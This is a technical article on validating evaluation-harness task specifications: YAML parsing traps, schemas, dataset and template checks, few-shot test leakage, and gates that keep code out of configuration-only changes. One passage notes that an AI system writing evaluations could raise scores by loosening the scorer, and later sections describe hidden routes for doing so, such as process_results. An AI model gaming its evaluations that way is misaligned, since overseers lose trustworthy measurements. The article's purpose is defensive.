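# Static validation and sanity baselines for evaluation task specifications

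## Task specifications and the ways a change can break them

Researchers measure what an AI model can do largely by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. An evaluation harness, or harness, is the program that loads the questions, builds a prompt from each one, collects the model's answers and scores them. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 57 harnesses and found that 91.2% support fixed question sets with reference answers and 89.5% can score with a deterministic rule such as exact matching.

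One harness runs many different tests, so each test is defined in its own file, the task specification. This file is usually written in YAML, a plain-text format of named fields and values. It specifies the dataset, the prompt template, the demonstration examples (solved questions placed in the prompt before the real one) and the scoring rule. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026), the paper behind a leaderboard for Portuguese, explains that these files let teams reuse and share a set-up and keep it the same across runs.

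A one-line edit to a task specification file can change every score a test produces. Static validation means checking the file for mistakes without running it. Sanity baselines are the scores of answers that no model produced, such as random letters or the reference answers. You can work out roughly what these scores should be beforehand.

### The path from specification to score

The details below follow lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source harness from the research group EleutherAI. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, used a modified copy to run its original Open LLM Leaderboard. Other harnesses use different field names for much the same steps.

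The example, here and in later sections, is a constructed one: no such benchmark exists. It is a science test with 1,000 test questions, four options per question, five demonstration examples and answers given as letters. The correct answer recorded in the dataset, known as the gold answer, is A for 220 questions, B for 240, C for 260 and D for 280. Its specification could look like this:

```yaml
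task: science_mc
dataset_path: json
dataset_kwargs:
  data_files:
    train: data/train.jsonl
    test: data/test.jsonl
test_split: test
fewshot_split: train
num_fewshot: 5
output_type: generate_until
doc_to_text: |-
  Question: {{question}}
  A. {{choices[0]}}
  B. {{choices[1]}}
  C. {{choices[2]}}
  D. {{choices[3]}}
  Answer:
doc_to_target: "{{answer}}"
filter_list:
  - name: letter
    filter:
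      - function: regex
        regex_pattern: '\b([ABCD])\b'
      - function: take_first
metadata:
  version: 1.0
metric_list:
  - metric: exact_match
    higher_is_better: true
    aggregation: mean
```

Suppose one of the 1,000 questions asks which planet has the shortest year, with the options Venus, Mars, Mercury and Earth. The gold answer is C.

The harness first loads the data. A dataset is divided into named splits, typically train, validation and test, and `test_split` specifies which one counts towards the score. If an author leaves that field empty, the harness evaluates on the validation split instead. A reviewer has to check the field's value as well as whether it is set, because it can name a split other than test. For instance, a complete example in *Your First Task*, the official lm-evaluation-harness tutorial, legitimately uses `test_split: validation`.

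The `doc_to_text` field holds a template written in Jinja, a notation that marks placeholders with double curly brackets. The harness replaces each placeholder with the matching entry from the dataset. The `doc_to_target` field supplies the gold answer in the same way. In the science task, the gold answer is a letter. In many multiple-choice tasks, it is the position of the correct option, counting from zero, so a dataset that counts from one would shift every gold answer by one place.

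The harness then takes five solved questions from the split named in `fewshot_split` and puts them before the planet question. It picks them at random by default, but an author can choose the first five in the split instead. A blank line separates the examples, and a single space separates each question from its answer. The rendered prompt is the exact text the model receives. It contains the five questions with their answer letters filled in, followed by the planet question ending in "Answer:".

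The science task uses the setting `generate_until`, which makes the model write text until it produces a stop sequence. That text must then be interpreted, which adds a step that can fail. A four-option test can instead use the output type `multiple_choice`. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture*, the harness then computes the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable one, so there is no text to interpret.

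Suppose the model writes "C. Mercury orbits closest to the Sun." An extraction filter has to turn this sentence into something that can be compared with the gold letter. The filter above searches for a capital A, B, C or D standing alone as a word, and its second step, `take_first`, passes a single response on to the scorer. It extracts C here, but it would wrongly extract A from a response that opened "A common mistake is Venus, but the answer is C", because the first capital standing alone is the article "A". lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* shows how an author can run several filters on the same responses and report a score for each, which makes differences between the filters visible.

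The metric `exact_match` compares the extracted letter with the gold letter and returns 1 if they agree and 0 if they do not. The harness averages these values over all the questions:

score = (1/1000) × Σ [f(rᵢ) = gᵢ]

In this formula, rᵢ is the model's response to question i, f is the extraction filter, gᵢ is the gold letter, and the bracket equals 1 when the two sides match. With 712 matches, the score is 71.2%. The formula depends on the model only through rᵢ, so every sanity baseline can work by replacing the model's responses with other strings.

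The file shows only some of the values a task runs with. An author can base one specification on another with an `include` line; the tutorial's example for a single subject of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has three lines and inherits everything else. The harness resolves that inheritance, adds its own defaults and applies any command-line options. The result, called the resolved configuration, can differ from what a reader of the file would expect. The documentation is unreliable on the defaults, because its pages disagree. lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference* gives 0 as the default number of demonstration examples, whereas lm-evaluation-harness' *TaskConfig* gives no number and leaves the choice to run time. According to the tutorial, `exact_match` is applied automatically to tasks where the model writes text, but according to lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring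 & Metrics*, such tasks have no default metric and the author must list one. The science task sets both values explicitly.

Defaults can also tie two settings together. In lm-evaluation-harness, the string that separates demonstration examples also serves as the stop sequence if the task's author doesn't set one. The science task doesn't set one, so a contributor who changed its separator from a blank line to a semicolon would also cut off every response at its first semicolon.

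### Why a project may accept only configuration changes

A configuration-only change edits task specifications or data and leaves the harness code untouched. The main reason to limit contributors to such changes is that they are easier to review. Someone checking the science task can read in its specification that it uses five examples from the train split and compares letters exactly, without tracing the code. The scoring code also stays the same, so any change in the score for the same recorded responses comes from the declared values or the data.

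Both points matter more when an AI system writes the evaluations. It can propose files faster than people can read code. An author with access to the scorer can also raise a score by loosening it, deliberately or by accident, which is much harder to do unnoticed in a file of thirty declared values.

Real projects have adopted rules roughly like this, though not always for these reasons. In an older example, OpenAI rejected evaluations with custom code for its Evals package but still accepted model-graded ones if contributors defined them in YAML. Inspect Evals, a public library founded in 2024 with contributions from the UK AI Security Institute, stopped accepting new evaluation code on 8 May 2026. Contributors now submit a short YAML file that points to their own repository. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* attributes the change to software dependency conflicts and a quality review too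 laborious to impose on every submission. It does not cite keeping the scoring code fixed as a reason, and the new arrangement could not achieve that, since the scorer is in the contributor's repository.

That difference affects how the maintainers check a submission. An automatic pass confirms that the file fits its schema (a formal list of permitted fields and types), that the repository is public and that the entry pins one exact state of the code. Because the YAML file only points to code, an edit that changes what it points to also triggers a review of the outside code by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude checks whether the named task exists there, whether the description matches it and whether the code does anything dangerous. According to the package page of the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), by late November 2026 the maintainers had also stopped accepting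 changes to the library's own code except from pre-approved contributors, though they still invited new listings.

The rule has weak points even when the scorer does not change. Many YAML specifications can call Python functions, so a project has to decide whether an edit that adds such a call still counts as configuration. Data edits are configuration-only by definition, but nobody reads a thousand changed rows as carefully as thirty fields. An unchanged scorer may also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe a metric in Hugging Face's Evaluate library that was meant to measure how well two image regions overlap but computed recall instead. It returned plausible numbers and raised no errors, and a user found the mistake only by comparing it with an independent implementation.

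### Four outcomes of a bad change

A faulty edit to a specification can end in four ways. The table gives a constructed edit to the science task for each.

| Outcome | Edit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| It does not load | `test_split: test` becomes `test_split: tset` | The harness finds no such split and stops |
| It loads but leaks answers | `fewshot_split: train` becomes `fewshot_split: test` | Prompts contain solved test questions |
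| It loads but scores wrongly | `[ABCD]` in the filter becomes `[ABC]` | All 280 questions with gold answer D score zero, so a perfect model gets 72% |
| It scores as written but measures something else | `num_fewshot: 5` becomes `num_fewshot: 0` | Scoring is correct, but the model no longer sees what an answer should look like |

A task that fails to load does the least harm, because somebody notices. A task can stop loading even if nobody edits its specification, so one that loaded when it was reviewed may fail a month later. Zhao and colleagues report that datasets such as `pile_freelaw` became unavailable to lm-evaluation-harness when their configuration changed on Hugging Face's servers, although the local files had not changed.

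Leaks are harder to notice because the run finishes normally, and the high score may even look like a good result. A leak can come from the template as well as from the wrong split. For example, if a contributor ends the template with "Answer: {{answer}}", every prompt will contain the gold letter.

Scoring often goes wrong because an assumption that held for one dataset or model fails for the next. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose right answer is that the answer is unknown. Its lm-evaluation-harness version hardcoded the positions of those "unknown" answers, and it silently misclassified more than 8,000 answers on a dataset where they were distributed differently. Extraction filters can fail in the same way. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had to let OpenAI's GPT-4o write out its MMLU answers because its interface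 gave them no option probabilities. The existing filter, which kept the first line and stripped the spaces around it, failed to parse the responses, so they replaced it with a pattern that looks for a letter after words such as "answer" or "choice".

The same paper has the clearest evidence on tasks that score as written but measure something else. Su and colleagues added two lines to the task's YAML file. One removed the space between question and answer in every run, and the other set the character between demonstration examples, for which they tried 30 options. The questions, examples and scoring rule stayed the same. MMLU scores with the best and worst characters differed by 18.3 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The choice of character also changed the ranking, with Qwen ahead of Gemma by 65.0% to 60.2% when it was an exclamation mark but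 behind by 41.5% to 49.2% when it was a hash sign. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may vary less, but size alone did not remove the variation, which was still about 16 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

Each of those 30 settings gives a valid test, and the harm comes from comparing scores from different settings. A specification therefore has a task version, the `version` field in the example, which authors increase when results from before and after a change should not be compared.

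It is hard to establish how often each outcome occurs. Zhao and colleagues classified 16,560 issue reports from their 57 harnesses and placed 41.4% of them in the stage where a harness loads models, datasets and scoring judges. That figure overstates problems with task files, because missing features and thin documentation make up 59.9% of the reports in that stage. Missing or insufficient validation caused 17.2% of all the reports, incorrect scoring or aggregation code caused 8.3%, and configuration errors caused 7.0%. Issue trackers contain only what users noticed, so leaks and scoring faults that raise no error are probably more common than these shares suggest.

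### Reading the file and executing the task

Some checks only read the submission. A program parses the YAML, compares the fields with a schema, looks for forbidden combinations and lists the differences from the previous version. These checks take seconds, need no data, and are safe even when the author is unknown, because nothing in the submission runs.

Other checks run the task without a model. They load the real dataset, resolve the configuration, render prompts, and pass prepared strings through the extraction filter and the scorer. The strings may be letters drawn at random (the random baseline), one letter repeated for every question (the constant baseline) or the gold answers (the gold-answer baseline). The tutorial for lm-evaluation-harness describes a `validate` command for the configuration and a `--write_out` option that prints prompts for inspection. Its sample command for printing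 prompts loads GPT-2, although filling in a template doesn't require a model.

The edits in the table show why a project needs both. A schema accepts `tset` because the field calls for a string, and the mistake surfaces when the harness tries to load the split. Reading is enough to catch `fewshot_split: test`, because two fields then name the same split, but if somebody had copied test questions into the train file, only a comparison of the data would reveal it. The pattern `[ABC]` is valid syntax, but running the 1,000 gold letters through the filter and scorer gives 72% instead of 100%. Running the task doesn't catch the drop from five examples to none, because a test without examples is legitimate. That change shows only when someone compares the old and new configurations.

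Sometimes a program ignores a valid value. Zhao and colleagues found a case in COMET, a tool for scoring translations, that nobody could have found by reading the configuration. A configuration that sets one option to `sparsemax` passes the schema check, but two of COMET's model types never forward the value, so the program falls back to `softmax`, a different function.

A real model's score is hard to use as a check on a task specification because nobody knows in advance what it should be. A result of 72% on the science task could come from a broken filter and an excellent model, or from a sound filter and a mediocre one. Only 8.8% of the harnesses that Zhao and colleagues examined can alert users when scores fall between runs. With prepared answers, the correct score is known in advance and the checks cost almost nothing to run, but a wrong gold letter in the dataset will still pass every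 one of them.

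## Checking the file: syntax, schema, references and templates

A checker validates a specification in steps, each relying on the one before it. It parses the text, compares the fields with a schema and applies rules that involve more than one field. It then confirms that the dataset and everything else the file names exist, and fills in the template with real rows. The first three steps need only the file.

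### Parsing, and values that parse wrongly

Parsing turns the file's text into names and values. It catches broken indentation and unclosed quotation marks. It also catches most unquoted template braces, because YAML uses curly brackets for its own mappings. EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* warns against writing `doc_to_text: Question: {{question}}` without quotation marks. PyYAML, the usual Python parser, rejects that line and an unquoted `doc_to_target: {{answer}}`. With single brackets, `doc_to_target: {answer}` parses without an error because it is a valid mapping with one key and no value, so only a type check will catch the mistake.

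Quotation marks cause quieter faults. In double quotes, YAML turns `\n` into a line break. In single quotes, it leaves two literal characters, a backslash and an n. Suppose a contributor wants answers in the science task to end at the first line break and adds this:

```yaml
generation_kwargs:
  until: ['\n']
```

The file parses and the value is a list of strings, as required, but models almost never write a backslash followed by an n. The setting also replaces the harness's default stop sequence, a blank line, so the task effectively has no stop sequence. A chat model usually ends its answer anyway, but a base model, which has only learned to continue text, has just seen five solved questions and will often write a sixth.

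Its effect on the score depends on the filter. The science task's filter takes the first letter it finds, so the score hardly changes and the main symptom is a slower run. A filter that took the last letter would pick up the answer to an invented question. Without a filter, a response that continued past its letter would fail the exact match.

Regular expressions need single quotes instead. The science task puts its pattern, `'\b([ABCD])\b'`, in single quotes so that the filter receives `\b`, the code for a word boundary. In double quotes, YAML turns `\b` into a backspace character. The result is still a valid string and a valid pattern, so the run continues without an error, but every model scores zero because responses don't contain backspaces. The same mistake with `\d`, the code for a digit, stops the run because `\d` is not a YAML escape and the parser rejects it.

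PyYAML makes other conversions that matter for task files:

| Text in the file | Value after parsing | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| `doc_to_choice: [yes, no]` | true and false | The options are no longer the words "yes" and "no" |
| `version: 1.10` | the number 1.1 | The new version looks older than 1.9 |
| `num_fewshot: 5`, and further down `num_fewshot: 0` | 0 | The later line wins without a warning |
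| `doc_to_text: \|` in place of `\|-` | a line break after "Answer:" | The prompt may end differently |

The last row has "may" because Jinja drops one final line break by default, but a harness can switch that off. The rendered prompt is worth checking for this line break because Su and colleagues found that a single character can change scores by many points.

A few small rules catch most of these errors. The checker can reject duplicate keys, backslashes in stop sequences and control characters in filter patterns, and require quotation marks around version numbers with more than one digit after the point. It can also show reviewers the parsed values in escaped form, where a real line break appears as `'\n'` and a mistakenly entered backslash followed by the letter n appears as `'\\n'`.

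### Types, required fields and unknown keys

JSON Schema is a standard format for describing which fields a file may contain and what type each one has. The following schema, in YAML notation, covers the twelve fields of the science task and two that a contributor might reasonably add:

```yaml
type: object
additionalProperties: false
required: [task, dataset_path, dataset_kwargs, test_split,
           fewshot_split, num_fewshot, output_type, doc_to_text,
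           doc_to_target, metric_list, metadata]
properties:
  task: {type: string, pattern: '^[a-z0-9_]+$'}
  dataset_path: {const: json}
  dataset_kwargs:
    type: object
    additionalProperties: false
    properties: {data_files: {type: object}}
  test_split: {type: string, minLength: 1}
  fewshot_split: {type: string, minLength: 1}
  num_fewshot: {type: integer, minimum: 0}
  output_type: {enum: [generate_until, multiple_choice]}
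  doc_to_text: {type: string, minLength: 1}
  doc_to_target: {type: string, minLength: 1}
  doc_to_choice: {type: [string, array]}
  generation_kwargs:
    type: object
    properties:
      until:
        type: array
        items: {type: string, not: {pattern: '\\'}}
  filter_list: {type: array}
  metric_list: {type: array, minItems: 1}
  metadata: {type: object, required: [version]}
if:
  properties: {output_type: {const: multiple_choice}}
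then:
  required: [doc_to_choice]
```

The line `additionalProperties: false` rejects unknown keys. Without it, `num_fewshots: 0`, with a stray s, would pass the schema, and the error would appear only when the harness tried to build the task. The line applies only to the level where it appears, so `dataset_kwargs` repeats it. A full schema would also repeat it inside the metric entries. According to the lm-evaluation-harness documentation of its configuration class, the harness treats any extra key in a metric entry as an argument for the metric function, so it would pass a misspelt `ignore_case` to that function instead of rejecting it.

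The harness catches some errors itself. The code in EleutherAI's *Task Class* passes the file's fields to a Python class as named arguments, and Python raises an error for any name the class does not define. An unsupported `output_type` also raises an error, which lists the available types. Python does not enforce the fields' data types, though. If a contributor writes `num_fewshot: "5"`, with quotation marks, the task object builds normally and the error appears only when the harness starts assembling prompts.

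The harness checks required fields even less strictly, since its configuration class requires only a task name. A missing `dataset_path` causes no error until the harness tries to load the data, and a missing version never causes one because the harness uses a default. A project that relies on task versions has to add its own check for the version field, as the schema above does.

Omitting an optional field can also make a run much larger. NVIDIA's *Tasks Catalog* describes MMLU-ProX, a multilingual version of MMLU, which runs in all 29 languages if the user doesn't name one. The program then makes roughly 350,000 requests without warning. A project can require such a field even if the harness doesn't.

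### Rules that involve several fields

Some values are valid on their own but not in combination. The `if` and `then` lines in the schema cover the most obvious case, a multiple-choice task without a list of options. A checker should be stricter than the harness, which logs a warning and continues without options if `doc_to_choice` produces something other than a list.

Other combinations leave a setting without effect. If the science task lists hand-picked demonstration examples under `samples` and also names a split for them, the harness logs a warning and uses the split. A `use_prompt` line replaces the question, target and option templates, so a reviewer could approve a `doc_to_text` that never reaches the model. Generation settings such as `until` have no effect unless the model generates text.

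JSON Schema has no standard way to compare the values of two fields, so checking that `test_split` and `fewshot_split` differ takes a line or two of ordinary code. This check guards against test questions appearing among the demonstrations.

These rules have to match the installed version of the harness. According to the front page of EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, the 0.5 preview adds a `formats` field, where a single word such as `mcqa` supplies the full prompt template, the output type and the scorer. Task files written for 0.4 still work. A project that allows `formats` should apply its rules after the harness has filled in these settings, because a rule that reads `output_type` directly from the file would check a value that the format will replace.

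Where a harness only warns, a project needs to decide whether the warning blocks the change. AMD's *Validate tasks in AgentKernelArena* gives a rule for AgentKernelArena, a benchmark that scores code on compiling, correctness and speed. A task with warnings is acceptable if someone justifies them, but any failed check must be fixed before merging.

### Datasets, splits, metrics and filters that must exist

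The misspelt split `tset` passes the schema above, and so would a reference to a data file, metric or filter function that does not exist. NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator checks this kind of reference in a separate step. NVIDIA's *nemo_evaluator.core.input* documents a function that raises an error if the requested harness or task is unavailable.

Building the task object in lm-evaluation-harness is a weak check on the data, because the harness downloads a dataset only when it is first requested. A checker has to request the data explicitly and count the rows. The science task should have 1,000 test questions, and a different number means that somebody changed the data or that the file points to different data.

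References also go out of date. The release notes for version 0.4.10 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, by Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, say that three established tests, GSM8K, WinoGrande and SuperGLUE, now use full Hugging Face dataset paths. Even a full path refers to the dataset owner's latest upload. The harness passes `dataset_kwargs` to the function that loads the data, so a task author can pin one exact version by adding a `revision` there. This protects against edits to the dataset but not against its deletion.

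A task's name is a reference too. The documentation requires names to be unique, but the loader in EleutherAI's *lm_eval.tasks* gives extra task folders precedence over the built-in ones. A contributed file that reuses an existing task's name would replace that task for anyone who loads the folder, so the checker should compare new names with the registered ones.

A validation script should check task names against the loader's `all_tasks` property, which contains only registered names. The loader's `match_tasks` function returns a name unchanged if nothing matches it, so a script that treats every returned name as found would accept any typo.

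### Rendering the template on every row

A template can be valid and still fail on particular rows. By default, Jinja prints a missing field as empty text, so a question with three options would simply show nothing after "D." in the prompt. Jinja's `StrictUndefined` setting raises an error instead. It does not object to a field that exists but is empty, so the checker has to test for that separately. The core of such a check for the science task is short:

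```python
from jinja2 import StrictUndefined
from jinja2.sandbox import SandboxedEnvironment

env = SandboxedEnvironment(undefined=StrictUndefined)
prompt = env.from_string(spec["doc_to_text"])
target = env.from_string(spec["doc_to_target"])

for i, row in enumerate(rows):
    prompt.render(**row)
    gold = target.render(**row)
    texts = [row["question"], *row["choices"]]
    assert all(isinstance(t, str) and t.strip() for t in texts), i
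    assert len(row["choices"]) == 4, i
    assert gold in {"A", "B", "C", "D"}, i
```

The test on the number of options is needed because a question with five options renders without an error but loses the fifth. The last line rejects gold answers such as "C" with a trailing space, which could make correct responses fail an exact match. It also catches a mistake that `StrictUndefined` misses. In lm-evaluation-harness, `doc_to_target` accepts either a template or a column name. A misspelt column name is a valid template without placeholders, so it can render as itself and make "anwser" the gold answer to every question.

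When the gold answer is a position counted from zero, the check for empty values must accept 0. A careless Python test treats 0 as missing and would flag every question whose first option is correct. Sutawika and colleagues list a fix for a bug of this kind in version 0.4.10 of the harness, in the function that assembles questions and answers.

Jinja can also list the fields a template uses without rendering it. In the science task, `doc_to_text` should use `question` and `choices` but never `answer`. A checker that enforces this will catch a template that prints the gold letter in every prompt. The rule has to name `answer` specifically, because a ban on all fields shared by the question and the target would reject some valid tasks. The harness's example for ARC, a set of school science questions, finds the gold position by looking inside `choices`.

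Rendering every row takes seconds, and samples miss rare defects. If 5 of the 1,000 questions lack an option, a random sample of ten rows has about a 0.99⁵, or 95%, chance of containing none of them. The harness's `--write_out` option prints only the first few prompts, but a person who reads one in full may notice a doubled "Answer:" or a missing blank line that no rule anticipated.

### Two existing checkers

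According to EleutherAI's *CLI Reference*, the `lm-eval validate` command performs seven checks. It checks that the named tasks exist and that mandatory parameters are present. It also checks the syntax of the configuration files, the dataset paths, the metric and aggregation functions, and the filters and their parameters, and it tests the templates with sample data. Version 0.4.10 added the command and stopped installing model libraries by default, so a project should be able to run it on a small machine.

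The reference gives each check a single line and doesn't define how strict it is. Types, unknown keys and rules across fields are not on the list. A project that wants to rely on the command, or on any other checker, can find out what it does by planting faults. It makes broken copies of a working file, runs the checker on each and confirms that it exits with an error. For the science task, a useful set would be:

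| Planted fault | Step that should reject it |
|---|---|
| `doc_to_target: {{answer}}` without quotation marks | Parsing |
| `num_fewshot: "5"` | Types |
| An extra line, `num_fewshots: 0` | Unknown keys |
| `output_type: multiple_choice` without `doc_to_choice` | Rules across fields |
| `test_split: tset` | Existence of the split |
| `metric: exact_mach` | Existence of the metric |
| `D. {{choices[4]}}`, one position too far | Rendering |
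| `until: ['\n']` | The special rule against backslashes |
| `[ABC]` in the filter pattern | None; only running answers through the scorer reveals it |

The harness's `--check_integrity` option runs the relevant part of its test suite. In the code in EleutherAI's *Entry Points*, this happens only after a model has loaded and leads straight into the full evaluation, so it isn't a static check. A copy of the test file on Hugging Face, *test tasks*, looks for newly added tasks and uses a standard one, `arc_easy`, if it finds none. The tests may therefore pass without checking the contributor's file. The test file also allows datasets to run their own code, so it is unsuitable for unreviewed files.

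The register of Inspect Evals, whose entries point to code in other repositories, has five automatic checks. They run on every proposal that touches an entry:

- **Size:** the proposal adds at most ten entries.
- **Schema:** the required fields are present and have valid types.
- **Repository access:** the address leads to a public repository on GitHub.
- **Pinned commit:** the entry gives the full 40-character identifier of a commit that exists there. A branch name would not do, because it moves whenever the author adds a commit.
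- **Duplicates:** neither the entry's name nor its task names are already in use.

Nobody can override these five checks, though maintainers can waive objections from the separate review by Claude. If a check fails, the contributor gets a comment naming it, and the checks run again after a fix. Checks this mechanical leave little room for false alarms, which is probably why the project allows no exceptions.

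The five checks confirm that an entry is well formed and refers to something that exists. They don't open the dataset, render a prompt or run the scorer. The schema deliberately allows any metric name so that new metrics need no schema change, but this means it also accepts misspelt names. The register defines its schema with Pydantic, a Python validation library that by default ignores unknown fields and converts the text "5" to the number 5. A project has to set `extra='forbid'` and `strict=True` to make Pydantic reject both.

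### Enforcing configuration-only changes

Letting contributors edit only YAML does not keep code out, because in lm-evaluation-harness the tag `!function` before a value makes the harness use a Python function from a script in the same folder. The harness's field reference lists six fields that support the tag, but the configuration class accepts functions in several more places, so a check based on the reference alone would miss some of the most powerful uses.

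| Where the code enters | What it can change |
|---|---|
| `doc_to_text`, `doc_to_target`, `doc_to_choice` | The prompt, the gold answers or the options |
| `process_docs` | The rows, for instance by dropping hard questions |
| `custom_dataset` | The whole dataset |
| `samples` in `fewshot_config` | The demonstration examples |
| `filter_fn` in a custom filter | The answer taken from each response |
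| `metric`, `aggregation`, `reduction` | How the harness computes and combines scores |
| `process_results` | The score of each question |
| `class` | Everything |

The six fields do not include `process_results`. When this field is present, the harness calls it first and uses its results in place of the configured metric. A file could therefore list `exact_match` under `metric_list`, as the science task does, but score answers by a different rule.

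The gate therefore needs a list of allowed fields, because a list of forbidden ones would have to grow with every release. The schema above already serves as an allow-list, since it rejects unknown keys and has no entry for `class`, `process_docs`, `custom_dataset` or `process_results`. An allowed field could still contain a `!function` tag, but PyYAML's `safe_load` raises an error on that and any other tag it has no constructor for, anywhere in the file.

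Before these checks, the gate should look at which files the proposal changes. For the science task, it would accept YAML files in the task folder and JSON Lines files in the data folder, and refuse everything else, including symbolic links, which can make a harmless file name point outside those folders. The gate must also run from the project's own branch, because a proposal could edit the gate along with the task if it ran from the contributor's copy. Inspect Evals is less strict and accepts proposals that change register entries and other files together, but it sends them through both its register checks and its standard code review.

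An `include` line can bring in another file, and lm-evaluation-harness accepts both absolute and relative paths, so a three-line file that looks harmless could inherit a `!function` from elsewhere on the machine. The gate should resolve each path to its actual location, refuse anything outside the task folder, and apply the same rules to every included file and to the merged result.

Datasets can contain code too. Older versions of Hugging Face's `datasets` library could run a loading script that came with the data if the user set `trust_remote_code`. The harness deletes that setting from `dataset_kwargs` if the library is version 4.0.0 or later, but passes it on to older versions. The schema for the science task avoids the problem by allowing only `data_files` in `dataset_kwargs`. The gate should also leave out the command-line option `--trust_remote_code` and refuse the field `unsafe_code`,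 which marks tasks that execute code written by the model.

Templates are the least obvious way to run malicious commands. Jinja expressions can access Python objects, and in an ordinary Jinja environment a malicious template can use this access to run commands. The rendering code above uses Jinja's sandboxed environment to prevent this, but that protects only the checker. If the harness renders the same template in an ordinary environment, the project still has to isolate the machine that runs the evaluation or have someone read unusual templates first.

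Many existing tasks depend on functions, so a complete ban is too strict for them. A project can instead allow references to functions in its own repository that the proposal doesn't change. The harness's loader can read a file without resolving its functions, as it does when it lists the available tasks, so a checker can collect the function names without running anything. If a proposal changes one of those names, a person should read the newly referenced function. Replacing a strict metric with a lenient one from the same script takes a one-word edit to a YAML file and changes the scoring as much as new code would.

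## Checking that demonstration examples do not come from the test set

A rule that `test_split` and `fewshot_split` must differ compares only their names, so it misses cases where a contributor leaves `fewshot_split` empty, points both names at the same file, or pastes test questions into the task specification by hand. A reliable check has to compare the questions themselves and distinguish three kinds of overlap, because they do different amounts of harm.

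### Three kinds of overlap

In the worst case, a test question appears in its own prompt as a solved example. The model reads the planet question followed by "C", then a few other solved questions, then the planet question again. It can answer correctly by copying the letter, so its answer doesn't measure what it knows.

In a milder case, other test questions serve as demonstrations. The prompt for the planet question might contain five solved test questions about magnets and cells. These don't reveal the answer to the planet question, so the effect on the score is usually small. The effect can be larger in reading tests with several questions about one passage, because the answer to one question may narrow down the answer to another.

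This kind of overlap also discloses test answers, which the score doesn't reflect. If a test has 1,000 questions and the harness draws five of them at random as solved examples for each question's prompt, about 99.3% of the questions appear with their answers in at least one prompt. Running the test once on a commercial model therefore sends nearly the whole answer key to the company that hosts the model.

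The third kind can occur even when the splits are separate. A demonstration may nearly duplicate a test question, as when the train split of the science task contains "Which planet in the solar system has the shortest year?" How much this matters depends on how the harness picks its examples. Suppose the train split has 5,000 questions and 20 test questions each have one near-duplicate there. With five random examples per prompt, each of those 20 questions appears with its near-duplicate with probability 5/5,000, so the expected number of affected questions is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 per run. If the same five examples appear in every prompt and one of them is a near-duplicate, its test question is affected in every run. Selecting the examples most similar to each question, as some researchers do, would probably affect all 20.

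Test questions can also appear in a dataset with a different name. AfriXNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, mostly in African languages, and its makers translated it from part of an older test called XNLI. Ogunade (2026), in *Structure, Association, and Decision Value*, found that 1,047 of AfriXNLI's 1,050 English sentence pairs occur word for word in XNLI's evaluation data. Ogunade was concerned with models trained on XNLI, a problem that no check on a task specification can detect. But if a contributor took demonstrations for the English version of AfriXNLI from XNLI's evaluation data, the prompts could also contain test questions, even though every dataset and split name would differ.

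### How lm-evaluation-harness picks and excludes examples

EleutherAI's published code for the harness's task class looks for demonstrations in a fixed order. It uses the demonstration split if the author names one, and otherwise any examples written into the file under `samples`. If the file has neither and the run requires demonstrations, the harness logs a warning and tries the split named in `training_split`, then `validation_split`. If both fields are empty, it uses the test questions and logs a second warning that this is "not recommended".

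The harness can take demonstrations only from the splits listed in the task file, so it may fall back on test questions even when the dataset has a training split. Both complete examples in the lm-evaluation-harness tutorial have this weakness. One uses GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and lists only `test_split: test`. It is safe as written because it uses no demonstrations, but if a user runs it with `--num_fewshot 5`, the harness takes all five demonstrations from the test set and ignores GSM8K's training split. Writing `num_fewshot: 0` in the file prevents this because the harness then ignores the command-line value.

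Other harnesses have similar fallbacks. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's lighteval looks for a train split, then a validation split, and can also take examples from the split it is scoring.

A separate rule determines whether lm-evaluation-harness excludes a question from the demonstrations in its own prompt. The task class passes the current question to the sampler, the component that picks the examples, only if the demonstration split has the same name as `test_split`. Otherwise, the sampler doesn't receive the question and can't exclude it. The table applies both rules to six files, assuming that the run uses demonstrations.

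| Fields in the file | Where the examples come from | Does the sampler receive the current question? |
|---|---|---|
| `test_split: test`, `fewshot_split: test` | Test questions | Yes |
| `test_split: test` and no other split | Test questions, after two warnings | No |
| `validation_split: validation`, `fewshot_split: validation` | The validation questions being scored | No |
| `validation_split: validation` and no other split | The validation questions being scored, after one warning | Yes |
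| `test_split: train`, `training_split: train` | The train questions being scored, after one warning | No |
| `test_split: test`, examples under `samples` | The file itself | No |

When the harness falls back to scoring the validation split, the exclusion rule still checks the empty `test_split` field. If the author names `validation` as the demonstration split, the rule compares "validation" with an empty value, finds that they differ, and doesn't pass the scored question to the sampler. The sampler then can't exclude that question, so it can appear among its own demonstrations. If the author leaves the demonstration split empty too, the two empty values count as equal and the sampler receives the question to exclude.

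Some datasets have only one split, often called `train`. If the task author names it in both `test_split` and `fewshot_split`, the sampler receives the current question and can exclude it, but other scored questions still serve as demonstrations. If the author names it in `test_split` and `training_split` instead, a question can appear in its own prompt, and the harness does not log the "not recommended" warning because it treats the split as training data. For a dataset of 1,000 rows, a better solution is to move five rows to a separate file for demonstrations and score the remaining 995.

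Examples under `samples` are harmless if the author wrote them as demonstrations. But if the author copied one from the test set, the prompt for that test question will include its answer, and the harness has no rule to prevent this.

Older versions of the harness, unlike the current one, removed the question being tested from every draw of examples, whatever the splits were named. They compared split names only to decide whether to draw a spare example. A task whose prompts could not include the answer to the question being tested under an old version may therefore include it now. In the notes for version 0.4.10, Sutawika and colleagues list a rework of the sampler and a fix for `fewshot_config` settings that did not reach the demonstrations. The check should run on the version that will produce the scores.

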